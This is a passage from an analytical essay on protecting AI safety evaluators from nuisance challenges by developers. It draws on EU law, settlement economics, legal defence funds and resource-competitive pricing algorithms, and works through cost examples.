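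These rules protect honest people who make an occasional mistake. They also let an attacker make several attempts without penalty, because the platform must handle enough bad complaints to establish a pattern before it acts. If each answer costs $40,000, an evaluator that suspends a challenger after five hopeless filings will already have spent $200,000.

EU data-protection law lets a regulator charge a reasonable fee for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" complaints, or refuse to act on them, without requiring a pattern. Companies can do the same with people's requests to see their own data. In two rulings, the EU's Court of Justice has explained what "excessive" means.

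In the first, from January 2025, the Austrian regulator had refused to act for a man who made 77 similar complaints against different organisations in 20 months and often telephoned with more requests. According to Arthur Cox (2026), the court held that the number of complaints was not enough to make them excessive. The regulator also has to show that he intended to abuse the process. If it does, it can either charge a fee or refuse to act, Privacy Daily (2025) reports. In March 2026, the court ruled in a case about the company Brillen Rottler that even a person's first request for their data can be excessive. According to DLA Piper (2026), the test is whether the person made the request with the abusive intention of creating grounds for a compensation claim.

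This test is unusually close to the definition of a nuisance attack, because it depends on motive and would cover an attacker who files only once. But CEE Legal Matters notes that the regulator must establish abusive intent from all the circumstances of the case. That could take longer than answering the complaint. The test might still help in obvious cases, such as a developer that offers to withdraw its challenge in return for softer wording on an unrelated finding.

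The EU's AI Act instead limits who can start a formal process about a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks. As adopted in 2024, Article 89 lets companies that build products on such a model complain to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. They must describe the facts and explain why they believe the model's provider broke the rules. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which must give reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

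Companies that use a model every day are likely to notice its faults, and the scientists on the panel have the expertise to recognise a serious risk. Both groups are much smaller than the general public, which makes a flood of complaints less likely. But a company that depends on a model may not want to antagonise its provider. A competitor might qualify to complain by building a simple product on the model, so the restriction wouldn't necessarily keep out an attacker with money. A civil-society group has no right to complain under either article, although a separate article lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The group would have to persuade the panel to issue a qualified alert.

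### Leaving challenges to public authorities

An audit scheme could go further and let only a public authority bring challenges. A developer or campaign group with an objection would take it to the authority, which would decide whether to pursue it. Officials can't pocket a settlement, so they have no financial reason to bring a hopeless challenge. They might still bring a weak one for publicity, as Rasmusen suggests prosecutors might. Attackers could also flood the authority with objections, and it would then need a screen of its own.

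The larger danger is that the authority does too little. Suppose it spends $1,000 examining each of the 100 objections and rejects all the nuisance ones, but has the staff or political support to pursue only five of the 10 serious ones. This would cost $300,000 in total, $540,000 less than the $840,000 merit check. But the authority would pursue 4.5 fewer serious challenges, saving $120,000 for each one it dropped. If leaving a serious mistake in a safety finding does more than $120,000 of harm, the merit check is better even though it costs nearly three times as much.

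*Putting the DSA into Practice* says that the EU's ambitious data-protection law proved a "paper tiger" where the authorities did not enforce it effectively, and that this influenced the design of the Digital Services Act. The newer law puts the European Commission in charge of enforcement against the most powerful platforms and sets strict deadlines for the authorities to act.

A deadline doesn't help if the authority can decide not to act. It might decline because it has no staff who understand the technical evidence, or because the government wants to attract the developer's investment. From outside, a refusal for either reason could look like the rejection of a weak objection. Requiring the authority to publish its reasons would make the difference easier to see, but would add some work to every refusal.

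Another safeguard is to let the original challenger continue alone. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The government can take over the case, but if it declines, the person can usually carry on. The government can also ask the court to dismiss the case. In an audit scheme with this rule, a challenger could still pursue a serious objection that the authority had neglected, while the authority could try to stop an obvious nuisance. But attackers could also continue whenever the authority failed to intervene, so the evaluator would still need some protection from the burden of answering them.

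## What can an overseer do to make itself a poor target?

Fees, bonds and screening make a weak challenge harder or more expensive to bring. An overseer can also give itself less reason to concede and reduce what it loses from each filing. The simplest way is to change what happens when it doesn't answer a challenge.

### Letting unanswered challenges fail

In the running example, the evaluator has to spend $40,000 because failing to respond would suspend the finding. Suppose instead that an unanswered challenge fails after 30 days, and the finding stays in force in the meantime. The developer can then win only at a hearing, where it would spend $30,000 for an expected award of $10,000. The evaluator can ignore the filing, and the developer has wasted $2,000. The evaluator can also ignore ten filings, so they no longer exhaust its budget.

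In Rosenberg and Shavell's 1985 model, reversing the default rule removes the pressure to settle. But it doesn't help an evaluator that can't tell whether the developer is bluffing, or one whose customers would take silence as an admission.

The evaluator could ignore honest challengers just as easily. The civil-society group with a 70% chance of winning a correction worth $40,000 would have to spend $30,000 on a hearing for an expected gain of $28,000. It would give up, and the error would remain. In *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, Shavell likewise assumes that victims who can't profitably go to trial receive nothing, even though they would be certain to win.

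A scheme could protect the group by requiring an evaluator that loses at a hearing to pay the challenger's hearing costs. That rule alone left the evaluator exposed to nuisance challenges. If the default were also reversed, the group would gain $17,000 on average by pursuing its case, while the developer would still lose about $19,400 by going on to a hearing. The evaluator could then safely ignore the developer but would have good reason to take the group seriously.

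Cheaper hearings would also help. If each side paid its own costs, the group would file whenever a hearing cost it less than $26,000, and the developer's threat would be credible only if a hearing cost less than $10,000. Any cost between those amounts would deter the developer but not the group, though the designers of a real scheme wouldn't know the figures so precisely.

A compromise is to have a referee decide unanswered challenges from the written submissions. This protects honest challengers from being ignored, but the referee would see only one side's argument. If the referee wrongly accepted even 1% of nuisance challenges, not responding would cost the evaluator $5,000 on average, and a challenge that cost $2,000 to file would still be profitable. The error rate would have to be below 0.4% to remove that profit, unless a short, cheap reply prevented most of the mistakes.

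### Refusing to settle

An evaluator that has to answer could still refuse to make concessions, but that policy is hard to keep when a concession would cost less than a $40,000 answer. In *A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits*, Rosenberg and Shavell (2004) proposed letting defendants make an irrevocable request that the court not enforce any settlement. A plaintiff who would lose money at trial would then have no reason to sue.

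Like any refusal to settle, this wouldn't stop an attacker that only wanted to burden the evaluator. The proposal would also need changing for AI audits, because a court's refusal to enforce a contract doesn't stop an evaluator from quietly replacing "unsafe" with "unsafe in some settings". An audit scheme could require the evaluator to give its draft to a third party before the developer sees it, and to publish every later change with the reasons. The evaluator could still correct real mistakes but would find it harder to hide a concession.

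*Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* (Sichelman, 2008) objects that defendants would also use the option to bar settlement against valid claims. In one example, a website steals a musician's songs and costs her $45,000 in profits. She is almost certain to win, but a trial would cost each side $50,000. Under Rosenberg and Shavell's assumptions, she could file for $350 and settle for $50,000, which is close to what she lost. If the website could bar settlement, she would not sue, because a trial would cost her more than she lost.

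The option would also fail to stop some very weak claims. Sichelman imagines an inventor with a bad patent who has a 0.1% chance of winning $1 billion. The expected award is $1 million and the inventor's costs are $500,000, so he would be willing to go to trial. The defendant would pay up to $3 million to settle, because a trial would cost it $2 million on top of the expected award. By Rasmusen's definition this is a long shot rather than a nuisance suit, though the distinction may not matter to the defendant.

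Sichelman concludes only that nobody knows how common these cases are, not that the option is worse than the alternatives. The musician's case is more worrying for AI oversight, because the civil-society group is in the same position as the musician. An evaluator that barred settlement could make the group drop a challenge that was probably right.

A narrower proposal might avoid this. In *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem*, Kozel and Rosenberg (2004) propose that courts enforce settlements only after a judge has reviewed the merits. The musician could pass that review and then settle. The proposal also covers meritless defences, so it could help a regulator facing a series of weak arguments from a company. An audit scheme might let the two sides negotiate only after a challenge has passed a quick merit check.

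Shavell's paper shows why it is hard to say whether settlements are good for society. Suppose a victim must spend $45,000 preparing a case and another $60,000 on a trial that would certainly win $100,000. Without settlement, the victim would lose $5,000, so they wouldn't sue. If the victim can settle for $90,000, the case is worth bringing, and people who might cause such harm have a reason to be careful. But where victims would have sued anyway, settlement weakens the incentive to take care, because a trial would have cost the injurer $165,000, including legal costs.

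Settlement can save more in trial costs than it adds in harm from accidents, or less. In one of Shavell's examples, allowing settlement raises the chance of an accident from 1.9% to 2.4%, but total costs still fall from about $6,200 to $5,000 because nobody pays for a trial. In another, victims settle a $100,000 injury for $90, so injurers take no care, and society would be far better off with trials. The model includes only valid claims, so it leaves out any benefit from preventing nuisance suits. Shavell adds that trials help to develop the law, which rarely matters to the parties.

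### Sharing the cost of an answer

A defender that faces many similar challenges can prepare much of its answer once. Rosenberg and Shavell describe a defendant facing 1,000 related nuisance suits. Preparing the facts common to all of them costs $20,000, and each suit needs another $50 of work. The average defence therefore costs $70, and anyone who would have to spend more than that to file won't sue.

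An AI evaluator could keep a reusable evidence file showing how it chose its tests, checked its software and interpreted the scores. Suppose the file costs $39,000 and each challenge then costs $1,000 to answer. With 40 challenges, the average cost is $1,975 per challenge, just below the $2,000 the developer spends to file one. If each answer cost $2,000 or more even with the file, the evaluator's average would stay above the developer's filing cost however many challenges it answered.

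Preparing the file before publishing the finding helps, because the evaluator has then already spent the $39,000 and would concede no more than $1,000 to avoid answering a challenge, even the first. This is expensive protection for a single finding, but it makes more sense if the same methods support a dozen. It would work less well if AI cut the cost of filing a challenge to $100.

Several evaluators could also share the cost of lawyers. The nearest working model may be Reporters Shield, a mutual defence fund for investigative newsrooms that began in 2023. According to GIJN's *How Reporters Shield Is Protecting Newsrooms from SLAPP Attacks Around the World*, members paid an average of $3,500 a year in 2024, and most could receive up to $500,000 towards legal costs. A member first contributes between $250 and $1,000 to each claim, up to four times a year. The fund doesn't pay damages.

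Such a fund can change a member's decision to settle as well as its finances. If the fund paid all but $1,000 of the $40,000 cost of answering the developer's filing, the evaluator would concede at most $1,000, and the developer would lose money by filing. This works only if the evaluator decides whether to settle, because the fund would face the original choice between a $40,000 answer and a cheaper concession. The evaluator's staff time would also give it a reason to settle, since legal cover normally pays for lawyers but not for the days that staff spend helping them.

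Membership fees alone couldn't support Reporters Shield at first. It had 30 confirmed members in 2024, who together would have paid about $105,000 a year at the average rate, so a single $500,000 claim would have used up almost five years of fees. Donations made up the difference, and INN's *Reporters Shield* says the fund has raised $15 million. Media Matters reportedly spent about that much on legal fees in 20 months, and at that rate a $500,000 limit would last 20 days. A fund like this can protect a small group from an ordinary lawsuit, but not from years of litigation against a very rich opponent.

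The Online News Association's *Reporters Shield* says that NGOs reporting in the public interest can join, not just news outlets. An AI watchdog that publishes investigations might qualify. This could matter to a group like the Midas Project, which ordinary insurers have turned down. An evaluator that mainly runs technical tests would have a weaker case for joining.

Two other funds support related work. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund helps people who face legal trouble for finding and reporting security flaws in good faith. Google provided its initial money, according to Axios' *Legal and lobbying aid arrives for cybersecurity researchers* (2023). AIWI's *LASST* describes a US fund for AI whistleblowers and their supporters, which can pay the cost of answering subpoenas. This fund is meant for company insiders, not outside evaluators, and it may no longer operate. Civic Tech Field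 Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* listed it as inactive in April 2026.

Companies can also agree in advance not to threaten testers. In January 2026, the bug-bounty platform HackerOne published standard permissions and legal protections for good-faith AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). These could prevent disputes over whether a tester had permission, but a developer could still dispute the result. There appears to be no defence fund specifically for AI evaluators.

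### When toughness is affordable

Rosenberg and Shavell suggest that a defendant expecting many nuisance suits might fight one at a loss to discourage the rest. Suppose the evaluator could settle each challenge for $20,000 or fight it for $40,000. Fighting costs an extra $20,000 now and saves $20,000 for every later challenge it deters. If one fight had a one-in-four chance of deterring all later challenges, it would be worthwhile only if the evaluator expected more than four of them.

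The evaluator also needs to have $40,000 available for each fight, which a group with the Midas Project's income could hardly afford even twice a year. The developer may be building a reputation for persistence, which Sichelman notes can benefit companies that regularly sue over their patents. A large developer might deal with dozens of evaluators over the years, while a small evaluator might challenge only two or three developers, so the developer would usually gain more from holding out.

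A shared fund could even this out, because a developer that sued any member would learn how the fund responds. Reporters Shield's lawyers answer legal threats with a forceful letter, which INN says shows the plaintiff that the member "will not capitulate". Such a letter costs much less than a trial. However, some members keep their membership quiet because they worry that seeming to have a rich backer will attract lawsuits.

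An evaluator known for answering every challenge in full discourages attackers who want a concession, but attracts those who want to waste its money and keep its staff busy. It would do better to become known for short answers that concede nothing. It should also publish the corrections it makes, so that honest challengers don't mistake firmness for a refusal to listen.

### Making defence grow more slowly than attack

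Computer scientists have designed systems in which a larger attack becomes steadily less efficient. King, Pettie and colleagues (2012), in *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense*, call a system resource-competitive if no honest participant ever has to spend more than

ρ(T) + τ,

where T is the attacker's spending, τ is the cost of normal operation and ρ is a function that ideally grows more slowly than T. They studied two people trying to exchange a radio message while a third jams the channel. With their method, each honest person's expected cost grows roughly as T to the power 0.62. An attacker who spends 100 times as much raises that cost only about 17 times.

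Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Bankrupting DoS Attackers*, applied the idea to a server flooded with requests, a case closer to a complaints desk. In the paper's simplest algorithm, the price of a request rises, like the bond that Alvarez and colleagues suggested. It starts at 1 unit, which is also the server's cost of handling a request, and goes up by 1 with each request. The price returns to 1 whenever an estimator calculates that at least one honest request has probably arrived since the last reset.

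The estimator only has to estimate how many requests were honest, not which ones, and it can perhaps do this from the usual rate at that time of day. This makes the method very useful to an overseer that can't tell an attacker's complaint from a sincere one. The method also works if the attacker uses hundreds of false names, which would defeat a limit on filings per person.

Suppose a desk normally receives one honest complaint a day, spends $10 reading each complaint and resets its price every morning. The table shows the worst case, in which the honest complaint arrives last.

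| False complaints that day | Attacker's fees | Desk's reading costs | Honest person's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| 9 | $450 | $100 | $100 |
| 99 | $49,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 999 | $4,995,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A single false complaint costs the honest side more than the attacker. But going from 9 false complaints to 99 multiplies the attacker's cost by 110 and everyone else's by only ten. A filter doesn't have this effect, because even if it blocked 99.9% of false complaints, doubling the number sent would double the number that got through.

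Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the combined cost to the server and its honest users is at most a constant multiple of

γ^(5/2) √(A(g + 1)) + γ³(g + 1),

where A is the attacker's total spending, g is the number of honest requests and γ measures the estimator's error, with 1 as the best possible value. With an accurate estimator, the cost of an attack therefore grows with the square root of what the attacker spends. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If both sides cared only about making the other spend more, the attacker's best choice would be not to attack. An attacker that profits from delay might still do so.

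This guarantee assumes that everyone knows the current price and pays it immediately. A second version allows for delays by changing the price less often, and performs almost as well if few honest requests arrive during a delay. Both versions assume that every request takes the same amount of work to handle, so an overseer would have to count a 4,000-page complaint as many short requests.

The estimator is harder to get right. If γ rises from 1 to 4, the first part of the bound becomes 32 times larger and the second part 64 times larger. An estimator based on last year's complaints could easily be off by that much if AI helped many more honest people to complain. The algorithm would then treat their complaints as an attack and raise the price for all of them.

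The fees honest people pay are a more serious problem. In the theory, a $1,000 fee counts the same whether a company or an unemployed person pays it, and an attacker could raise the price to keep one important complaint out. The desk could refund the fee if the complaint proved sound, but the person would still have to find the money first.

Raising the fee with each challenge works much better for reviews that cost a few dollars each than for a $40,000 audit challenge. If the evaluator charged the full $40,000 for the first challenge, the civil-society group couldn't afford to file even when nobody was attacking. If it instead started at $400 and added $400 each time, the attacker's total fees wouldn't catch up with the evaluator's total costs until the 199th challenge, when each side would have spent almost $8 million.
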